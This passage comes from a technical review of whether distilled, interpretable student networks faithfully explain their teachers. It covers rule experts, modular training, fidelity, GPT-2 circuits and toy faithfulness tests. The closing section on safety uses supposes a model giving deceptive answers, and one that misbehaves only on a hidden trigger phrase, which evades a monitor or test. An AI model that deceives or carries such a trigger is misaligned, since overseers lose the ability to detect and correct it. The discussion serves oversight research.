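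The division into experts also seems to depend on how the student was trained. With standard training, one expert is active on every token and the others specialize. When Oldfield and colleagues varied the number of active experts at random during training, this shared expert largely disappeared, and the layer copied the teacher almost as well. Two different divisions can therefore fit the same MLP. The layer as a whole corresponds to a known part of the teacher, but its experts are better understood as groups of tokens.

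### Carving a classifier into rules

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, replace the final part of an image classifier with modules that are logical rules, a method they call "route, interpret, repeat". The classifier, which is the teacher, has a feature extractor that turns an image into a list of numbers and a few last layers that turn those numbers into a class. Ghosh and colleagues keep the feature extractor unchanged and train simple models to predict named concepts from its output, such as whether a bird has grey legs. The rules use only these concepts.

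Each round trains a selector and an expert together, both of which take an image's concepts as input. The selector outputs a number between 0 and 1. The expert predicts the class in a form that converts to a logical formula, such as "grey legs and not a solid belly". The expert learns by distillation to match the teacher's output probabilities, with each image weighted by the selector's number. Training also adds a penalty whenever the selector's average output falls below a target, called the coverage, because the selector could otherwise give high numbers only to the easiest images.

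The following numbers are invented. The classifier decides whether a bird is a warbler, a positive logit means yes, and the target coverage is 0.4.

| Image | Teacher's logit | Selector | Expert's logit | Handled by | Teacher minus expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 | Expert | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.6 | Expert | −0.1 |
| 3 | −2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Remainder | −3.0 |
| 4 | −3.0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | Remainder | −2.5 |
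| 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.0 | Remainder | −1.6 |

The selector's average is 0.42, so there is no penalty. The expert handles the images with a selector value of at least 0.5, and the remainder handles the other three. To build the remainder, Ghosh and colleagues retrain the teacher's last few layers to output the values in the last column. Each image's weight is 1 minus its selector value, so image 5 counts nine times as much as image 1. The retrained network is the teacher in the next round, which has a new selector and a new expert. The process stops when the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the remainder's accuracy falls below 70%.

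Image 5 shows how the student can disagree with the original teacher. The teacher slightly favours "warbler", but the difference that the remainder learns favours the opposite answer. A second-round expert imitates this difference, and only one expert makes the final prediction for each image. The training loss also includes a small term for the correct label, which should prevent many such mistakes, but it trains the later experts to match the correct label rather than the teacher.

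The data sets below contain photographs of 200 bird species, photographs of 50 kinds of animal, images of skin lesions, and chest X-rays used to detect fluid around the lungs. ResNet is a convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer. The bird and animal scores are accuracy, and the others are AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

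| Data (teacher) | Target coverage of each expert | Covered by all experts | Teacher | Experts, covered images | Experts and remainder, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (ResNet) | six at 0.2 | 90% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Birds (ViT) | six at 0.2 | 95% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Animals (ResNet) | 0.4, 0.35, 0.35, 0.25 | 91% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Animals (ViT) | six at 0.2 | 94% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
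| Skin lesions | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 90% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 | 98% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

In most rows the targets add up to more than 1. Each target applies to the selector's average over all training images, including those that earlier experts already handle, so a later expert may add a smaller share of new images than its target. For the bird images with a ResNet teacher, six experts cover 90% of the test images, an average of 15% each.

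The remainder keeps the hardest images, and the original teacher also does badly on them. The figures for birds with a ResNet teacher imply that the remainder classifies roughly two thirds of its 10% correctly. Comparing the experts with the teacher favours the experts, because only the teacher's score includes the hardest images. Ghosh and colleagues conclude from this comparison that their experts don't compromise the teacher's performance, but on all images the experts and remainder together score 0.02 to 0.05 below the teacher.

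*Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning* (Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich, 2023) applied the method to five diseases on chest X-rays. Four or five experts per disease covered 90–97% of the images and matched or slightly outperformed the teacher, again without the hardest cases. The early experts tended to take every image that showed the disease, so the researchers set separate coverage targets for images with and without it. Here too, the division into modules depends on a training setting.

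The X-ray experts also have a practical use that doesn't depend on the teacher's mechanism. Adapting them to images from another hospital took about 6.5 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 776 trillion for the original network.

### Are the rules readable, and are they the teacher's?

The rules vary widely in how easy they are to read. With a ViT teacher, an expert needs six concepts on average to recognize a rhinoceros auklet, a seabird. With a ResNet teacher, it needs about 80, and one expert uses 105 of the 108 available concepts. A formula with 80 terms is hard to follow even if each term has a clear name.

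The experts do divide up the work within a class. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert relies on a solid belly pattern, another on a multicoloured back and a third on grey legs, whereas a single interpretable model applies the same rule to every photograph. Ghosh and colleagues checked how important these concepts were in two ways:

- They set the experts' ten most important concepts to zero, and accuracy fell by 53%, compared with 28% and 42% for two methods that use a single rule. This shows that the student depends on the concepts.
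- They trained a small network to translate the ten concepts back into the teacher's features, and then let the teacher's own last layers classify the image. This recovered about 90% of the teacher's accuracy above chance, compared with 75% for a single-rule method.

The translation test is more relevant because it involves the teacher. But it shows only that the concepts contain enough information for the teacher's last layers to use. The teacher may normally get its answer from other features.

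In another experiment, Ghosh and colleagues changed the teacher in response to the student's rules. The teacher was a classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds on images in which waterbirds usually appeared over water. It recognized 96% of waterbirds over water but only 67% over land. The rules extracted for the misclassified waterbirds included the concept "forest". They then added layers to the teacher that remove background information and retrained it. Experts extracted from the new teacher recognized 89–91% of waterbirds on either background, and their rules no longer included background concepts.

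This is good evidence that the teacher used the background, but the researchers had designed the data set to make it do so. The evidence is also about a concept, not a module. Ghosh and colleagues hypothesize that a trained classifier "encodes several interpretable models", each suited to some of the data. If so, the same groups of images should reappear when the coverage targets or the random seed change, but the published results don't include this check. The selectors sort images only by their concepts, so an expert identifies a class of inputs for which one rule works. The feature extractor, which does most of the teacher's computation, remains unexplained.

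### Penalties that make a network modular

A network can also become modular without a teacher if training penalizes connections between distant or unrelated neurons. In brain-inspired modular training, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, place the neurons on a plane and add a cost for wiring to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ (length of connection) × |weight|

The length of a connection grows with the horizontal distance between the two neurons it joins. Every few hundred steps, the algorithm also swaps pairs of neurons within a layer if this shortens the wiring, which doesn't change what the network computes. When two outputs of a formula depended on different inputs, the network split into two separate parts, visible in a drawing. The method lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.5% to 98.0% and raised the error on one formula about tenfold. However,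 separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions. A network that added two numbers modulo 59 developed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them lowered its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, in which all three modules work on the same answer. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) distinguishes structural modularity, which concerns connections, from functional specialization, the extent to which a part of the network can do a subtask independently.

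Clusterability measures how modular a network's structure is without requiring a drawing of the network. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, divides the neurons into groups with as little weight as possible between the groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained networks are often more clusterable than randomly initialized ones, and that training can increase clusterability with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, found that the clusters in pretrained models were still highly entangled. They therefore added a "clusterability loss", which encourages clusters that don't interact, so that each can be studied separately.

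Either penalty could be used in distillation, because it depends only on the student's weights and can be added to any loss that compares the student with a teacher. If that loss compares only outputs, the penalty will make the student modular whether or not the teacher is. Bridges also compare activations between layers, so if a slightly stronger penalty made the bridge losses much worse, this would suggest that the teacher doesn't keep the corresponding computations separate. The penalties would also have to work on larger networks, since Liu and colleagues' networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor in at most two hours.

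### Language models with experts built in

Mixture-of-experts language models already have modules, so researchers can study them without distilling anything. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), researchers automatically generated a description of each expert's role and tested the descriptions on new prompts. One test was whether the model ranked an expert higher on prompts written for it than on prompts written for other experts. The researchers conclude that experts, unlike the MLPs of dense models, behave as "causally coherent units". Each expert is part of the model under study, so there is no teacher for it to match. But testing which prompts activate an expert doesn't show what the expert computes, and the same is true of an MxD layer.

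*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite conversion, from a modular teacher to a dense student. The method scores the experts in each layer, combines a selection of them into one dense layer, and trains the result to match the teacher's output probabilities. In tests of 350 variants on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, the choice of experts mattered most. The best variants kept a few experts whole, without averaging their weights.

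Such a dense model could help test modular students, because researchers know which of its neurons came from which expert. They could train an MxD layer to copy one of the dense model's MLPs and check whether the layer's experts match the original ones. The training that follows the conversion may blur the boundaries between the original experts, so it would be best to run the test both before and after that training. If the layer's experts did not match the original ones even before the training, MxD experts would be poor evidence about the parts of any other teacher.

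## Why equal outputs do not settle the mechanism

Distillation trains a student to reproduce its teacher's outputs, but many different computations can produce the same outputs on the same inputs. This is the main objection to treating a readable student, whether weight-sparse or modular, as an explanation of its teacher. Even two networks with only two neurons each can produce the same outputs through different computations.

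### Two ways to compute XOR

The XOR function takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the teacher and the student compute it like this:

teacher: ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

student: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

A teacher and a student can both compute the XOR of two bits, a and b, in different ways. One of the teacher's neurons counts the ones, and the other cancels the count when it reaches two. The student has one neuron for "a without b" and another for "b without a".

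| a, b | Teacher's neurons | Teacher's output | Student's neurons | Student's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The teacher and student give identical outputs on the four inputs that define XOR. At (0.5, 0.5), however, the teacher gives 1 and the student gives 0. For any input (a, b) in the unit square, the outputs differ by twice the distance from (a, b) to the nearest edge, so the networks agree only on the edges.

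The teacher and student also react differently to ablation, even on the original four inputs. Removing the teacher's cancelling neuron changes its answer for (1, 1) from 0 to 2. Removing either of the student's neurons leaves its answer for (1, 1) correct but makes it miss one of the two cases where the answer should be 1. Someone who had studied only the student would expect no single neuron to matter for (1, 1), but in the teacher both neurons do.

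Comparing the hidden neurons would reveal the difference. The teacher's neurons have the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the student's don't, so no encoder could predict the student's neurons from the teacher's. The student's neurons are both zero for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), so no decoder could recover the teacher's neurons from them either. But bridges compare only the residual stream. If each network computed XOR inside a single MLP, the stream in both networks would hold a and b before the MLP and the answer after it, and the bridges would fit perfectly.

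Two networks can agree on every possible input and still use different mechanisms. The formula 2 · ReLU(a − b) − a + b gives the same result as the student for all a and b, but it uses one neuron and a direct path from the inputs. Without that neuron, the formula gives −1 for (1, 0), while the student without its matching neuron gives 0.

### Students that miss their teacher's outputs

The XOR example assumes that the student reproduces the teacher's outputs, but distillation often fails at this. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity to the teacher. Like Craven and Shavlik, they measured fidelity mainly by the share of test examples on which student and teacher agree.

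Each student had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could in principle have matched the teacher perfectly. With a small network for handwritten digits and hundreds of thousands of extra images, teacher and student agreed on more than 99% of test images. With a ResNet-56, a much larger network, on photographs from 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest training set tested. When the teacher was an average of five such networks, the best student reached 86% agreement.

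A student may fail to match its teacher because it has not seen enough inputs to determine the teacher's function, or because training fails to find a match that exists. Stanton and colleagues found the second reason more important, because students often disagreed with the teacher on the images they were learning to copy. A smaller ResNet-20 agreed with a teacher of the same size and architecture on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

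They then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, the student still learned a different function, but with 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Draye and colleagues' sparse-attention models have the advantage of starting as copies of the original, but Gao and colleagues' bridged students do not.

Agreement figures also need a baseline, because two accurate models agree on most inputs whether or not one has copied the other. If one model is right 95% of the time and another 75%, they must agree on at least 70% of inputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore distilled some students from a different teacher and measured how closely they agreed with the original teacher. The agreement was often nearly as high as it was for the original teacher's own students.

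These experiments mostly concern image classifiers from 2021, and *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) partly revises their conclusions. It reports that higher fidelity correlates with larger gains from distillation, especially on small data sets, where Stanton and colleagues had found a weaker and less consistent relation. But fidelity was always below 100%. Where the student and teacher disagree, a correct explanation of the student's answer explains an output that the teacher didn't produce.

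### What happened to GPT-2's circuits

DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer student of the twelve-layer GPT-2, with 82 million weights instead of 124 million. It is dense and was not meant to be interpretable, but researchers know several GPT-2 circuits well enough to look for them in the student. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the two models on a task that involves continuing a sequence of numbers scattered through short phrases, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2."

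Both models solve this task, and several attention heads have the same role in each. The table shows how much the model's preference for the correct number fell when Haskins and Adams ablated one head. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

| Role of the head | In GPT-2 | Fall | In DistilGPT-2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated elements | Layer 1, head 5 | 28% | No counterpart | – |
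| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | Layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Carries them to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | Layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Finds the latest number, to add one | Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | Layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

The student depends much more on each head than the teacher does, probably because it has no backup heads. It also seems to have merged two of the teacher's MLPs into one, and it has no equivalent of the teacher MLP that pushed the answer towards the wrong number. An engineer who used the student to predict the effect of a head failing in GPT-2 would greatly overestimate the damage.

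The matches between heads are also less informative than they look, because the student's designers initialized it with every other layer of the teacher. In all three matched pairs, the head number is the same in both models, which would happen by chance about once in 1,700 cases. The student's layers 2, 3 and 4 probably began as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9, so their heads had their roles before distillation started. The matches are evidence that distillation can preserve a mechanism the student already has, but they are weak evidence about whether a student that starts from random weights would learn the same one.

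Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, studied the same pair of models on two other tasks. One task is to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. GPT-2 gives such numbers a total probability of 0.86, and DistilGPT-2 gives them 0.75. The student's layer 4, head 1 attends in almost the same pattern as the teacher's layer 9, head 1 (correlation 0.945). Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student actively moving the mechanism to a shallower layer. But Haskins and Adams matched the same pair of heads on number sequences, so copying is the simpler explanation.

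The other task is to complete "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". GPT-2 prefers the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that the student favours whichever name has appeared more often. They attribute the failure to the student's lack of depth, since most of the heads in the teacher's circuit are in layers 6 to 11. This explanation is uncertain if the student began with copies of some of those layers. Their patching tests also covered only seven heads, which they located in the student using the teacher's layer numbers.

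Haskins and Adams had developed a score meant to detect such internal differences automatically. It matches each teacher component (an attention head or an MLP) to the most similar student component and computes

A = average over matched pairs of S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

S is the similarity of the two components' activations. I_T and I_S measure how much each component matters for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the name task, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.92. But Haskins and Adams report average preferences that imply about +3.2 for GPT-2 and −0.5 for DistilGPT-2, so their student favoured the wrong name on average.

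The score is high because it counts all components equally. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs, and most barely matter for any one task. If 146 of them are unimportant in both models and have a similarity of 0.95, while the ten important ones have no counterpart, the score is still 0.89. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a model of a different type that learned from a different teacher, scored 0.77 on number sequences. Weighting the average by importance would make the score a better test of whether the student has kept the teacher's circuit.

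### One network, several explanations

Comparing student and teacher assumes that the teacher has one mechanism for the student to match. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability identify a single explanation. They trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could list and check every candidate explanation.

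One of these networks computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched all its sub-networks for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found many. For each circuit, they found several ways to read its neurons as logic gates, all consistent with the activations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. An algorithm for XOR has intermediate variables, such as "both inputs are 1". The researchers looked for neurons that could stand for each variable and tested them with interchange interventions. They ran the algorithm and the network on another input, copied the variable's value and the corresponding activations into the original runs, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms, and each passed every test in several different places in the same network.

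This is a serious problem for mechanistic correspondence, since an interchange intervention is the kind of matched intervention that should establish it. A student could match one valid description of its teacher while an equally valid one looks quite different. The XOR network is an extreme case, however. It has only four possible inputs, so there are few activations to swap in and few chances for a wrong description to fail. Testing a language model on varied text would rule out far more wrong descriptions, although the model also has far more sets of neurons that might pass by chance.

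A related difficulty is that a large model may use several mechanisms for one task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, extracted circuits from Llama-3.1-8B for addition and for remembering which object is in which box. The circuits scored as follows, where 1 matches the full model's performance.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
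|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task, so the model probably handles the two tasks differently. The circuit from the mixed examples does well on both, but you can't tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. Nearly all its connections are also in at least one of the separate circuits.

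Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, for example with two people instead of three, or active instead of passive sentences. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that question and 0.27 on naming the eighth.

A student might therefore use the same mechanism as its teacher on one form of a task but not on another. Gao and colleagues' two steering results may not extend to strings and colons in other contexts.

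### Copies that fail beyond the training data

The XOR networks disagreed on inputs outside their training and test sets. The same happens with simplified versions of trained transformers. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares a transformer trained on balanced brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, with several simplified versions of it. The simplified versions closely matched the original on bracket structures like those in the training data but diverged from it on unseen structures.

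One simplification made each attention head read only the token with the highest score. The simplified model handled deeply nested brackets better than the original, so a reader who trusted it would expect the original to succeed where it fails. Overestimating a model in this way is particularly bad for safety.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how sparsity itself can cause an unfaithful copy. Olah, of Anthropic, calls the note very preliminary, but its example is simple enough to follow completely. The network to be copied replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, which takes two neurons per number:

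y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The copy is a transcoder, trained to use as few active features as possible. On random lists that contain mostly zeros, it finds the right neurons. Olah then repeated one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. When 5% of the lists were p, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognizes all of p and outputs all of p. The original network has no such feature. The correct solution needs three active features for p and the memorized one needs only one, so a penalty on active features favors memorization. The extra feature appears when the repetition and the sparsity penalty are strong enough together.

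Suppose, with invented numbers, that p = (1, 1, 1), that the memorizing feature outputs p times ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and that the other features are off near p. At p, the feature outputs (1, 1, 1), which matches the network. If x₂ falls to 0.9, the network outputs (1, 0.9, 1), but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Each transcoder output depends on all three inputs, while each network output depends only on its own input. An explanation based on the transcoder would therefore describe connections that do not exist in the network.

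Weight sparsity should make this failure less likely, because the memorizing feature would add six nonzero weights and the copy would still need the ordinary features for every other list. But Gao and colleagues' students also limit how many activations can be nonzero, and some of their training code is deliberately repetitive, so their circuits are worth checking for features that recognize one stock piece of code.

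Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write directly to later layers, have a different weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) tests them on a toy model with a known circuit. The model computed its answer in several steps, one building on another, but the transcoders reproduced its behaviour with a sum of one-step computations.

### Tests where the answer is known

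In most studies of real language models, nobody knows the correct circuit, so a wrong explanation can go unnoticed. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried to avoid this problem with a small model whose neurons are readable from the start. The model has five layers and was trained on simple English stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token, so its output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

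To check that the neurons are readable, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for random guessing. Small groups of neurons (median 12) were enough to reproduce individual predictions, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to".

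The researchers then treated one MLP as if its neurons were unknown and tried to recover them with two common methods. A sparse autoencoder received only the MLP's output and had to reconstruct it. A transcoder received the input and had to predict the output. Both had 8,192 features with eight active, so they could have represented the true vectors exactly. The researchers compared each true vector with the most similar one each method had learned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors have the same direction.

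| Method | Relative error in the output | Average similarity to the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |

Random vectors would score roughly 0.23 on this comparison, so both methods found something real. The transcoder did better in every variation the researchers tried, including those where its form differed from the MLP's. They conclude that copying a computation is a stricter requirement than copying a representation, which supports the student approach in general.

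The transcoder's output error was only 1%, but its learned vectors were on average about 45 degrees away from the true ones. The average gives rare neurons the same weight as common ones, so the transcoder may have recovered the common neurons almost perfectly and missed the rare ones, which barely affect the error. Reporting the similarity separately for common and rare neurons would show whether this happened. Missing the rare ones would still matter to anyone looking for unusual behaviour.

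Korznikov and colleagues also distilled a sparse teacher into a dense student, the reverse of other work in this field. The 1,024-neuron student learned to predict the output of the 8,192-neuron teacher MLP with a relative error of 0.078. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each teacher neuron, and about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each student neuron. One student neuron mixed four unrelated patterns, including words for body parts and expressions of time.

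Each teacher neuron was spread over only about 20 of the 1,024 student neurons. This is more interesting than the figure of 150, which follows almost automatically from the widths, since eight teacher neurons for every student neuron, times 20, makes 160. Each student neuron's weights were also close to a weighted average of the weights of the teacher neurons spread over it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline. The superposition hypothesis predicts this pattern, here in a natural language model instead of a hand-built toy model.

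Researchers could next distil the dense student into a new sparse network and check whether the 8,192 original neurons reappear. This would test, at least for one MLP, whether distillation can recover a dense network's hidden sparse structure. The test would be limited because the models are small and Korznikov and colleagues made only the MLPs sparse. The attention blocks are dense, so the true mechanism that moves information between tokens remains unknown.

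Transformers with deliberately planted circuits also provide known answers. Sheng and Fu mention two such benchmarks. Tracr compiles a human-written program into a transformer's weights, and InterpBench provides transformers with planted circuits. A bridged student of a compiled transformer should reproduce the program's intermediate steps, and every node in its circuit would be either right or wrong. Success would be necessary but not sufficient for trusting the method on trained networks, which are much less tidy than compiled ones.

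### Narrowing the alternatives

The best reply to the objection is that a student can be required to match far more than the final output. In Olah's analogy, many sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list, but two that must also have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. Transcoders and bridges use this principle, although the computation inside each step can still differ.

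Matching activations isn't always enough, since Olah's example went wrong even with a single layer and an almost perfect match. Olah then made the transcoder also match the network's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This removed the memorizing feature, but some other features came out slightly wrong. In the XOR example, both networks output 0.9 for a = 0.9 and b = 0, but raising b slightly raises the teacher's output and lowers the student's, so comparing their Jacobians would distinguish them there.

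Matching Jacobians also has problems. Comparing them in full would take too much compute, so Olah estimates the comparison by measuring the effect of small random changes. A copy can also match the Jacobian without matching the mechanism, by adding features that barely activate but have large gradients. And if the original network is in superposition, part of its Jacobian comes from interference between concepts, which a clean copy shouldn't reproduce. According to Haskins and Adams's review of earlier work, Jacobian matching makes distilled students rely less on shortcuts but doesn't guarantee that they learn the teacher's mechanism.

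*Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes a more targeted approach that trains specific circuits in the student to align with the teacher's. This could help researchers transfer a mechanism they already understand into a smaller model, but it can't help them discover one, because they have to know the teacher's circuit before training the student.

Interventions and unusual inputs narrow the possibilities further, and they work best together. The two XOR networks differ on (0.5, 0.5), an input new to both, and testing them on the four standard inputs would not predict how. Ablating a neuron exposes a difference even on the standard inputs. For a language model, this suggests steering the teacher on several forms of a task, given Rai and colleagues' results, and on kinds of text that the student never trained on. Each successful test would rule out some explanations, though Méloux and colleagues'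 results suggest that more than one may always remain.

### Which safety uses need correspondence

Méloux and colleagues question whether a single true explanation is necessary. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit met that standard because they used it to find an input that also fooled dense models, regardless of the mechanism those models use. The standard is easier to meet for some safety purposes than for others.

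| Use of the student | What has to match the teacher |
|---|---|
| Running it in place of the teacher | Nothing, since people inspect the model they use |
| Suggesting inputs that may make the teacher fail | Nothing in advance, since people can try each input on the teacher |
| Finding a change that corrects the teacher | The effects of that change |
| Watching the teacher's internal state while it runs | The link between the student's channel and the teacher's state, including in new situations |
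| Predicting the teacher's behaviour where nobody can test it | The mechanism for that behaviour |
| Showing that the teacher has no hidden harmful behaviour | Every relevant mechanism, with none missing |

For the first two uses, a mistaken belief about the teacher does little damage. Running the student instead of the teacher is practical only where a readable student is capable enough, as with Ghosh and colleagues' chest X-ray rules. Stanton and colleagues point out that people often also want the student to inherit properties of the larger model, such as well-calibrated confidence or robustness. This requires the student to match the teacher's outputs closely, but not its mechanism. When the student only suggests inputs to try, a false lead wastes the time spent testing it.

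Corrections to the teacher are an intermediate case. If a researcher finds a channel in the student that seems to control a harmful behaviour, translates it into the teacher's representation and changes the teacher, the result is easy to observe. The researcher should also test whether the change damages unrelated behaviour and whether it holds for different wordings, because a direction that works on the tested examples may not be the one the teacher normally uses.

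Monitoring is harder to verify. Suppose a student channel is active whenever the teacher produces a deceptive answer in the training text. The encoder may have learned to detect the teacher's representation of its own intent, or features of the prompt that usually accompany deception. Either encoder would do equally well in tests on similar text. If the teacher deceives in response to a new prompt that lacks those features, only the encoder that detects intent would raise an alarm.

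The last two uses depend on correspondence because nobody can check the result against the teacher's behaviour. Tests of output agreement give only weak assurance. If teacher and student agree on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. At that rate, a service handling a million requests a day would produce about 300 disagreements. If the teacher misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase that is absent from the test set, the test gives no evidence about whether the student reproduces that behaviour, and the student may have no circuit for it.
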